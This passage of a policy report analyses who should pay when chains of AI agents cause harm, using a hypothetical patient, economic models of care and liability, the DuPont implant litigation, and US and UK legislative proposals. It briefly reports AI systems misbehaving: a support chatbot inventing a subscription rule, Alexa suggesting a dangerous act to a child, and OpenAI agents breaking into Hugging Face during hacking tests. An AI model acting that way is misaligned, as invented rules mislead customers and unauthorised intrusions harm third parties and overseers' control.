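American law limits what these clauses can do. Regulation E restricts a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, usually to $50 for a lost or stolen card reported within two business days, and a contract cannot waive that protection. However, if a consumer gives someone access to her account, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) warns that consumers may therefore be liable for payments they never intended their agents to make.

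No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent falls under that exception. A customer could argue that software is not a "person", and the bank would probably reply that the company running the agent is one. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

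### Which clauses bind an outsider

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, so the effect on Marta depends mainly on whether she agreed to the clause.

| Clause | Parties | Effect on Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on B's liability | B and the pharmacy | None on her own claim against B |
| Indemnity for A's losses | A and B | None, but it affects who finally pays |
| Exclusion of liability for a defective agent that injures her | A and Marta | Void under the directive |
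| Limit on liability for purely financial loss | A and Marta | Binding unless contract or consumer law forbids it |
| Responsibility for her agent's payments | Her bank and Marta | Binding as far as payment and consumer law allow |

Together, the last two clauses can leave her with most of a loss. If her assistant sends €4,000 to the wrong account, the bank's terms may leave the loss with her, and A's terms may limit its liability to the price of her subscription. The bank's clause does not stop her from suing B, but she has no contract with B and would face the usual obstacles to recovering a purely financial loss without one.

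Some companies try to bind outsiders through their website terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require anyone other than an account's owner or authorised user who accesses its data through the bank's systems to cover the bank's resulting losses, regardless of any agreement with the customer. The bank treats the access itself as consent. American courts sometimes enforce such terms against a visitor who knew or should have known about them, so a provider whose agent regularly logs in to customers' accounts may be bound. A pharmacy that only receives a payment from one of those accounts has not used the bank's website, so it has not agreed to the terms.

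## Whether liability makes developers build safer systems

The rules for dividing a loss after an agent chain harms someone may also affect how carefully companies build their agents, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists have analysed this incentive since the 1970s with simple models of accidents. They had factories, cars and waste dumps in mind, but the models are easy to apply to companies whose agents act on one another's messages.

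### When a safety check is worth its cost

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a standard version of the model. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Spending another euro on care is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than a euro.

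For a single safety check that costs c, this means the check is worthwhile if

c < (fall in risk) × L.

A company that will bear only a share s of the loss makes the check only if

c < s × (fall in risk) × L.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents from providers A and B will together cause a loss of €100,000 in the coming year. Each company can spend €3,000 on a check that lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. A's agent could state every unit in full, and B's could ask when a message is ambiguous.

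| Checks made | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| One | €3,000 | €6,000 | €9,000 |
| Both | €6,000 | €2,000 | €8,000 |

Each check costs €3,000 and reduces expected loss by €4,000, so both are worthwhile. Whether A and B carry them out depends on the liability rule.

### Why companies that share a loss may both neglect safety

If A and B are strictly liable and split the loss equally, a €3,000 check that saves €4,000 in total saves only €2,000 for the company that runs it, so neither company checks.

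Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, find the same weakness in a model of two firms that dump hazardous waste in one landfill. When one firm dumps more, the other pays for part of the extra damage. Strict liability therefore deters both firms too little, and joint and several liability doesn't change this as long as both can pay.

Economists call this free riding in teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that a team needs an outsider who can run an incentive scheme that does "not balance the budget", meaning that what the members pay or receive need not add up to what the team loses or earns. If A and B each had to pay the full €100,000, each would save €4,000 by checking, and both would check. But the victim has lost only €100,000, so the second payment would have to go to somebody else, such as the state.

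A contract can also solve the problem. If the law makes A bear the whole loss, A saves €4,000 with every check, whichever company makes it. A will make its own check and can offer B, say, €3,500 to make the other, which leaves both companies better off.

Like an indemnity, this works only if A and B have dealt with each other beforehand. A must also be able to verify that B checks. Otherwise B has no reason of its own to spend the €3,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes more generally that a rule that leaves one party without exposure encourages that party to invest too little. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability across the layers of an agent system.

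The same conflict can occur between agents. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that verifies a claim or flags a risk uses time and computing power, often for another agent's benefit. The paper tests 18 models in a game where an agent chooses whether to give up reward to uncover a danger facing another agent.

### Why fault-based liability can do better

Now suppose that liability is fault-based, that victims can always prove carelessness, and that a court would regard each €3,000 check as proper care. A company that made its check then owes nothing, while one that skipped it pays the whole loss if the other company checked, and half if neither did.

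If B checks and A does not, the risk is 6% and A alone is liable, so A's expected payment is €6,000. If neither checks, the risk is 10% and A's expected half is €5,000. Either way, A does better to spend €3,000 on the check, and so does B.

The result does not depend on the equal split. Suppose the court would make A pay 80% when both are careless. B's expected bill is then only €2,000, which is too little to justify a check, but A's is €8,000, so A checks. That leaves B as the only careless company, with an expected bill of €6,000, so B checks too.

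Suppose two careless companies together face €10,000 in expected damages, which they could avoid by spending a total of €6,000 on checks. However a court divides the €10,000, at least one company's share will be more than the cost of its own check. That company will start checking, so the two will not both stay careless. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) reaches this result for a broad class of sharing rules, and *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) gives a proof.

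The proof requires that a company pay for all the harm if it alone was careless. Kornhauser and Revesz point out that proportionate liability does not meet this condition, because nobody pays the careful company's share. If A's share is half, skipping the check costs A 6% of €50,000, or €3,000. The check also costs €3,000, so even a slight doubt about whether a claim against A could be proved in court would make skipping the check cheaper.

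Under fault-based liability, a 2% risk remains even when both companies check, and the victim bears the whole loss if harm occurs. Because careful companies don't pay for that loss, they have no financial reason to ask whether they should use agents for a risky task at all. Shavell notes that strict liability gives them this reason.

Fault-based liability also encourages only the precautions that a court would recognise and expect, and courts have had little opportunity to say what they expect of an AI agent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the vast majority of American tort cases are settled or dismissed, so few produce a precedent. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, however, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks negligence law can still push AI companies towards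 better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### How the chance of proof changes behaviour

Victims cannot always prove carelessness, and they may often fail to when the harm involves a chain of agents. Let q be the probability that a victim can prove it, and assume for now that she can prove it against either every careless company or none.

| What the other company does | Expected cost of skipping the check | Cost of checking | A company checks if |
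|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | q × €6,000 | €3,000 | q is above 0.5 |
| Skips its check | q × €5,000 | €3,000 | q is above 0.6 |

Above 0.6, both companies check. Below 0.5, neither does, although the law on paper is the same.

Between the two values, each company checks only if the other does. A check costs €3,000. At 0.55, a company that skips its check expects to pay €3,300 if the other company checks, but €2,750 if the other skips too. The outcomes in which both check and both skip are therefore each stable. The companies themselves would prefer that both skip, because €2,750 is less than the cost of a check. Golding's model can also produce two such stable outcomes.

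A small increase in q, victims' chance of proving their case, could therefore make an industry more careful. Disclosure orders, presumptions and good interaction logs all raise q. If they raise it from 0.55 to 0.65, careless companies start checking, without any change in who is liable or for how much.

The thresholds depend on the assumptions. Suppose the evidence against A and the evidence against B are independent, as they might be if each company's log shows only its own mistakes. Under joint and several liability, a careless company would then risk being the only one the victim can prove was at fault, and owing her full compensation. At a q of 0.55, if both companies were careless, each would expect to pay almost €4,000 instead of €2,750. Both would check whenever q is above 0.5.

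Courts may instead award damages only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, the rule Kornhauser and Revesz use for their main argument. If A alone is careless, this rule covers 4 of the 6 percentage points of risk, so A expects to pay q × €4,000 and would check only if q were above 0.75. Whether A checks therefore depends as much on the strictness of the causation test as on the quality of the logs.

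For agent chains, q may be well below all of these thresholds. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that under worst-case assumptions, nobody can determine which agent was responsible for an attack. It adds that some harms show up only in statistics, so no individual victim can show that an agent harmed her. In such cases q is close to zero, and fault-based liability gives a company almost no reason to be careful.

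### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell gives the example of a defendant with $30,000 in assets that faces $100,000 in liability. The defendant treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has.

In the example, the contract between A and B stops working if A has only €50,000. Each check reduces A's expected payment by 4% of €50,000, or €2,000, so A will neither make its own check nor pay B for one.

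Shavell found that the problem is less severe under fault-based liability, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose A has €60,000 and B is careful. Under a strict liability rule that puts the whole loss on A, a check would save A €2,400, which is less than the check costs, so A skips it. Under fault-based liability, the check would save A €3,600, so A makes it. This advantage disappears if victims can prove carelessness only 80% of the time, because the saving drops to €2,880 and A skips the check.

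Insolvency can also spread from one company to another, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose B is penniless, A has €60,000, and both are strictly liable. A can add a spending cap that would reduce the loss from an accident from €100,000 to €70,000. Under joint and several liability, A would owe the full amount and lose its entire €60,000 with or without the cap, so the cap would save it nothing. If A owed only half, the cap would reduce its bill from €50,000 to €35,000.

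Joint and several liability still works better if provider A can pay the full amount, because A then also takes provider B's share of the harm into account. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better when companies have limited assets. Their conclusion qualifies the case for joint and several liability, because that rule may make small providers less careful when another provider is insolvent.

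*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in practice. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation, and extending liability to companies that have money and can control what the injurer does. A court or legislature might use the last of these to hold a large model developer liable for harm caused by small agent providers. Something similar happened to suppliers of medical implants.

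### When lawsuits reached the suppliers of medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sought compensation from DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied the roughly five cents' worth of polymer in each implant.

According to Galasso and Luo (2019), *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, compared with total revenue from jaw implants of a few thousand dollars.

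DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of any permanent implant, and other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

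To check whether the fall in implant patents had another cause, such as patients losing confidence in implants, Galasso and Luo also compared American firms with foreign ones. The foreign firms sold to similar patients but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms. Innovation in polymers didn't decline, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

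In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any benefit from having fewer dangerous implants.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A large AI developer likewise supplies a general-purpose model to many small agent providers, some of which may go bankrupt after a serious accident. A developer afraid of lawsuits might ban the use of its model for prescriptions, as DuPont did for permanent implants, while continuing to sell it for other uses.

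The comparison is weaker on control, because a model developer has more of it than DuPont did. DuPont had the money that Shavell's remedy requires, but it did not design the implants and had told their makers to rely on their own medical judgment. A model developer can test how its model handles ambiguous instructions and retrain it. Making the developer pay for errors it could have prevented in this way is therefore more likely to improve safety. Making it pay because a provider set the wrong dose limit is less likely to do so, because the developer, like DuPont, did not make the decision that caused the harm.

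### When lawsuits made devices safer

The suppliers in the implant study had little influence over safety. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers lawsuits against manufacturers instead. It follows 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020 and matches major lawsuits with the companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new products.

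During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the affected category. Competitors in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much. But the companies' other products and their patenting did not decline, and applications recovered soon after the case ended.

The devices that companies did introduce were safer by several measures. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems for devices introduced during a lawsuit, and a still smaller share for those introduced afterwards. Companies were also more likely to file safety-related patents during a lawsuit, but not after it ended.

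The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on new products. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate injuries per patient. Doctors may also have avoided using devices from a troubled category on their sickest patients, which would make those devices look safer than they were.

The study also supports the point about evidence. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers report problems with about 100 types of device to a non-public database, which collected 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but hidden reports did not have this effect. Lawyers could not see the pattern of problems in the hidden reports, so they could not sue over it.

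Other studies contradict the idea that liability generally discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite 1993 findings that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In earlier work, they found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, possibly because doctors then had less reason to want safer equipment. These studies suggest that the effect depends on who is liable, because companies often make a product safer if they can and tend to leave the market if they can't.

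### What AI developers have changed

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI developers. Some companies have changed their products after something went wrong, but in several of these cases no lawsuit was involved.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three cases in which a company responded to a mistake by its AI system. Amazon updated Alexa after it suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. A Chevrolet dealer switched off a chatbot that had agreed to sell a $70,000 car for $1. Cursor's support chatbot invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device, and many customers cancelled. The company apologised, refunded them and promised to label replies written by AI.

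Haykel mentions no lawsuit in any of these cases. Bad publicity and lost customers were apparently enough. This helps people who use well-known products, but in an agent chain the careless company may be one the public has never heard of. Marta was never a customer of provider B, so she cannot put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription.

Some safety changes did follow lawsuits. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time, and a year later it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In August 2025 another family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

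The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but it cannot show how much. Both companies also faced newspaper investigations and angry parents, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Any of these might have been enough. To isolate the effect of the lawsuits, a researcher would have to compare developers that families sued with similar ones they did not sue, as Galasso and Luo did for medical devices. That is hard here because the inquiry covered most of the large developers at once.

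Other evidence suggests that liability may not make developers build safer systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies respond to real harm with minimal or even counterproductive changes. It reports, for example, that Meta allowed its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role-play after families had sued Character.AI, so those lawsuits had not deterred Meta by then. But other companies may have responded differently, and a lawsuit is a weak deterrent before a court has issued a judgment.

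Even a good record of companies' responses to AI incidents would not show whether people are safer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts reported responses into types, from immediate restrictions to technical changes and legal penalties. Its case studies describe what companies, courts and others did after each kind of failure, such as lawyers filing briefs with invented citations. The paper states that these accounts do not measure whether the responses reduced harm.

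Developers may also improve safety without any threat of liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of the AI supply chain in which businesses pay more to build on a safer AI model, because accidents cost them money. Competition among these businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This incentive covers only harm that the businesses pay for. If the pharmacy and the insurer do not have to compensate Marta, they have less reason to pay B and C for safer agents. Liability for the companies that use agents could therefore lead developers to invest in safety even if the developers are never sued.

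In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A wealthy company with such an exclusion must pay for accidents itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A company that can't pay damages without insurance becomes judgment-proof, so liability gives it less reason to take care.

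### Whether liability chills useful work

Critics of liability often cite the American insurance crisis of the 1980s. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the liability system had created so much uncertainty that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and towns, could not afford insurance or get it at all. Agent chains could create similar uncertainty, because neither companies nor insurers know what courts will expect of them.

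*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that innovation and accountability are compatible. It uses examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that companies that document their safety work thoroughly gain a competitive advantage and face less legal uncertainty. It also notes that American courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, as evidence of reasonable practice. That would give companies some of the guidance they lack.

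These comparisons are less reassuring for small companies. A nuclear operator can afford a department to write safety documents, but a start-up with five employees may not be able to. *Catastrophic Liability* also says that companies which acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to a standard strengthen the case for holding them to it. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to do so.

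Withdrawal is most plausible for open models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor the copies, repair them remotely or charge each user for the risk. Like DuPont, it could face large claims over uses that earn it almost nothing, and might stop publishing models.

The exemption for non-commercial open-source software in the new EU Product Liability Directive deals with part of this problem, because only the company that builds the software into its product is liable. Congress used a similar solution for implants. But the company building the agent may be small and unable to pay. If a law protects open models in this way, some victims will go without compensation unless the money comes from elsewhere.

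### Defensive design and missing records

Liability can also lead companies to spend money protecting themselves in court instead of protecting users. A's assistant might ask Marta to approve every message it sends. After the fiftieth request she would approve everything without reading it, but A could still show a judge that she had agreed. A court can discourage this by asking whether the approval gave her a real chance to notice the mistake.

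Liability can also delay improvements, because changing a product can look like an admission that it was defective. Galasso and Luo note that a new design may be strong evidence of a defect in the old one, though American states differ on whether plaintiffs may use it. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. This advice could be dangerous for software that a company could otherwise repair within a day. A rule that prevents plaintiffs from using a repair as proof of an earlier defect would remove this reason for delay, but it would also exclude some useful evidence.

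Liability may also lead companies to keep fewer logs. Suppose B is careful and good logs would give a victim an 80% chance of proving that A was careless. Skipping the check would then cost A €4,800, so A prefers to spend €3,000 on it. But if deleting its logs cuts the chance of proof to 40%, skipping the check costs only €2,400, and A's cheapest option is to skip the check and delete the logs. Holding the missing logs against A would remove the advantage of deleting them.

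### Harms too large for any company to pay

A catastrophe would make even the richest developers judgment-proof. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) say damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure fails. They doubt that insurers could cover that much.

Suppose a company worth €50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing €1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is €1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €50 million. A safety programme that costs €100 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by €500 million but the company's expected loss by only €25 million, so a company that cared only about money would reject it.

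Weil and colleagues propose larger punitive damages, including after near misses. Courts add punitive damages to compensation to punish and deter. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court would add €10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the company's expected punitive damages from that accident would be €1 billion, which would give it good reason to fix the flaw.

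The proposal works only if a warning accident happens before the catastrophe and a court can estimate how bad things could have been. An estimate ten times too high could bankrupt a company over a small mistake. Most European legal systems do not award punitive damages, so the proposal would be easier to adopt in the US.

Shavell's alternative is direct regulation. A rule requiring a test before release works even if the company could never pay for the harm, provided the regulator knows which test to require and can check that the company ran it.

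## Strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Marta normally has to prove carelessness, a defect or a breach of data protection law before anyone pays her. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed ways to make this easier or unnecessary. The proposals differ in who pays first, what the victim must prove and who ultimately bears the cost. Most would help with the €60,000 she lost through the overdose, but few would return the €4,000 that went to the wrong account.

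### The case for existing law

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing US liability laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

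On 9 October, the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

One advantage of existing law is that courts can apply it today. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently doesn't think the common law is enough on its own.

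It is unclear what existing law requires. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents, or on how careful their developers must be. The Institute for Law & AI warned in an earlier statement to senators that courts, which can rule only on the cases before them, may be slow to respond. The administration could reply that courts would also need years to interpret a new statute.

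Under this approach, Marta sues and the company that loses pays. To recover for her injury, she must prove fault or a defect. She would probably not recover the €4,000 in negligence, because American courts, like English ones, rarely compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial loss. A rule that followed Bessent's words would help her more than the negligence law he defends, which makes creators liable only when they were careless.

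### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies responsible for hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute that generally requires proof of human intent.

According to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill has separate tests for two kinds of company:

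- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

Both could face civil claims and criminal charges, and the federal and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

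Roll Call instead describes the developer's test as "reckless design". A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, whereas a company that "should have known" may never have thought about the risk. The second test is much easier for a victim to meet, but it is a low standard for sending somebody to prison.

The bill would help a victim like Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. It would not help Marta, because no agent in her chain hacked anything. Even if an agent had stolen the €4,000 by hacking, she might be unable to sue, because the current Act requires at least $5,000 in losses for most civil claims.

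Critics would object that the bill makes developers pay for other people's crimes. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* called a similar proposal "bad economics and bad law". That proposal, part of a financial bill, would make AI providers liable for illegal uses of their tools unless they took reasonable preventive steps. The senators' supporters can answer that the criminal is often impossible to find or too poor to pay, and that no outside criminal was to blame at Hugging Face.

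The bill was at a very early stage in the autumn. Hawley announced it on 29 September. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) still described it as a plan the next day.

The liability framework that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested is also limited to cyberattacks and would not cover either of Marta's losses. It is not a bill, and it leaves open who would pay first and what a victim would have to prove. A company proposing its own liability may favor a mild version, but Altman's support makes it harder for other developers to argue that any new liability would ruin them.

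### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress use discussion drafts to get comments before formally introducing a bill.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers would therefore pay first, and would bear the whole cost unless they could pass some of it on through prices or contracts.

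Marta would no longer have to show what a careful company would have built, but she would still have to show whose agent caused the overdose. If all three agents ran on one company's model and "developer" meant the company that trained it, she would have a single wealthy defendant. If the agents used three different models, or "developer" meant the provider of each agent, she would need the logs again. She could recover the €4,000 only if the final text counted lost money as harm.

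The argument for strict liability is partly about fairness. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would shift risk from society to companies "seeking vast revenues". The argument against it is that a model developer made to pay for other companies' mistakes might withdraw from the market, as DuPont did. Trahan could reply that a developer can charge more for risky uses or demand reimbursement from a careless provider. That works for large customers, but a bankrupt provider can't reimburse the developer.

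Other proposals try to deal with bankruptcy directly. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If B had gone bankrupt, Marta could therefore continue her case against the pharmacy, although she would still need grounds for holding it liable.

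The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for American states. Its product liability bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, and would divide the final cost by each one's actual contribution. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the second bill, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes caused by frontier models, so Marta could not use it.

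Ohm's version of strict liability is also narrow. LaCasse reports that Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious injury or death. It would not cover a misread prescription, however serious the injury, because that is not a cyber incident.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to combine strict liability with punitive damages for near misses. According to Stanciuc, he told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

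In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Under this proposal, courts could also award punitive damages even if the developer had no bad intent.

The size of the award follows from the harm that the company could never pay for. For the company worth €50 billion that might cause €1 trillion in harm, that part is €950 billion, so at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the expected unpaid harm is €950 million. With a 10% chance of a warning accident first, the punitive damages should be

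€950 million ÷ 0.1 = €9.5 billion.

The developer pays first and bears the cost. A victim must prove harm and causation to get compensation, and must also show evidence of the wider danger to get punitive damages. Marta could claim her €60,000 under strict liability only if a court considered the agents in her chain dangerous enough. Her €4,000 claim would face the usual obstacles. Neither loss seems to offer much evidence of the wider danger needed for punitive damages.

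American constitutional law is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be valid. Nine times Marta's €60,000 is €540,000, far below €9.5 billion. Defenders of Weil's position can cite *TXO* (1993), an earlier case in which the leading opinion compared the award with the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused. But the potential harm in that case came from a failed scheme to obtain oil and gas royalties, and it is easier to value than the harm from a catastrophe that never happened.

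### Paying the victim first: self-driving vehicles

All the proposals so far make Marta sue the company that is supposed to bear the cost. British law on self-driving vehicles separates the two questions. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a claim works like this:

1. A vehicle that is driving itself causes an accident.
2. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective.
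3. The insurer claims the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

The insurer must pay passengers and the vehicle's insured user as well as strangers. It can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault. The Act covers death, injury and property damage, with exceptions such as damage to the vehicle itself. It does not cover purely financial loss.

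In the case of Marta's overdose, an insurer would pay her €60,000 and then pursue A, B and C. It would need the same logs and experts as she would have, but it could afford them, and she would not have to wait for the result. In the EU, the insurer could take over her rights under the new Product Liability Directive and claim the full amount from A or C, even though B is insolvent.

Even if a law extended the insurer's duty to financial losses such as the €4,000, the insurer could recover only from companies that Marta could have sued. If German law gave her no claim against B, the insurer would have none either and would have to bear the loss.

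Insurers would object that the trigger is clear for cars and vague for agents. Everybody can see a car crash, but a wrong dose looks the same whether an agent or a pharmacist caused it. A law could answer this by defining the trigger in practical terms, such as a pharmacy filling an order without any human reading the original prescription. The pharmacy's records should show whether anyone read it.

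The British system is largely untested. The government plans to bring the wider Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Who would be the vehicle's insurer in an agent chain

A car has one insurer, which a victim can find through the number plate. Marta's chain of agents has no equivalent identifier. A law would have to choose whose insurer pays first, and there are three plausible candidates.

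| First payer | Marta's overdose | Marta's €4,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's insurer | The pharmacy's insurer pays | Marta deployed A's agent, so she claims on her own policy, if she has one | Consumers are deployers too |
| Insurer of the user's provider | A's insurer pays | A's insurer pays | An outsider may never have heard of A |
| Insurer of the platform where the agents met | The platform's insurer pays | The platform's insurer pays | There may be no platform |

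The deployer is the natural choice when a business uses an agent to deal with the public. Marta knows her pharmacy, and pharmacies usually have liability insurance already. The deployer is a poor choice in the case of the €4,000, because there the deployer is a private person, who would need insurance against her own assistant.

Provider A could add the cost of cover to Marta's subscription. But the patient who went without medicine because B's agent had ordered three times too much for Marta does not know that she exists or which company supplies her assistant.

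A platform could refuse entry to uninsured agents and would hold the complete record of the messages they exchanged. It could also charge a small premium for each transaction, based on what was at stake. This is the best arrangement in theory, but it requires a platform operator, and A's assistant may find B's agent through an open protocol that has none.

A workable rule would make the company whose agent or staff took the last step before the harm pay first, through its insurer. The pharmacy dispensed the tablets, so its insurer would pay for the overdose. A's agent sent the money, so A's insurer would pay the €4,000 if the law covered such losses. The last company may be the least to blame, and it would be unfair to make it bear the cost permanently, but this rule only requires it to pay first.

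### Compulsory insurance and the problem of shared models

The British model depends on compulsory insurance, but a law could also require insurance without changing anything else. If B had to be insured, its insurer would pay B's debt to Marta after B went bankrupt. She would still have to prove that B was liable, and the insurer would pay the €4,000 only if liability law let her recover it. The insured companies would pay for this through their premiums and pass most of the cost on to their customers.

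Insurers can price car accidents because crashes are largely independent of one another, but agents that share a model may all fail on the same day. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €100,000 loss. The expected total is €1 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims in a typical year, but if all the pharmacies fail together, it faces €100 million in claims at once.

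| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | About 10 pharmacies a year harm someone | A bad model update harms a patient at every pharmacy once in 100 years |
| Average yearly cost | €1 million | €1 million |
| Cost in a bad year | More than €2 million less than once in 500 years | €100 million |

The average cost is the same, but the insurer in the second column must have €100 million available at all times. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds about €8 million to the yearly cost. The premium for each pharmacy rises from a little over €1,000 to about €9,000, although the pharmacies are no more dangerous.

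If all the pharmacies use the same model, insuring more of them makes the bad year worse. An insurer could cover customers that use different models, but it would have to know which model each agent used, and providers can switch models overnight. The insurer also has no long record of losses from which to estimate that 1%.

For this reason, compulsory insurance could turn into a ban. If no insurer offers cover, nobody can legally use the agent, and the Verisk exclusions have already made it easier for insurers to refuse. A legislature could respond by requiring only modest cover and capping what insurers pay for any single failure. But with a cap of €20 million on the €100 million disaster, each victim would get only a fifth of her loss, which for Marta would be €12,000.

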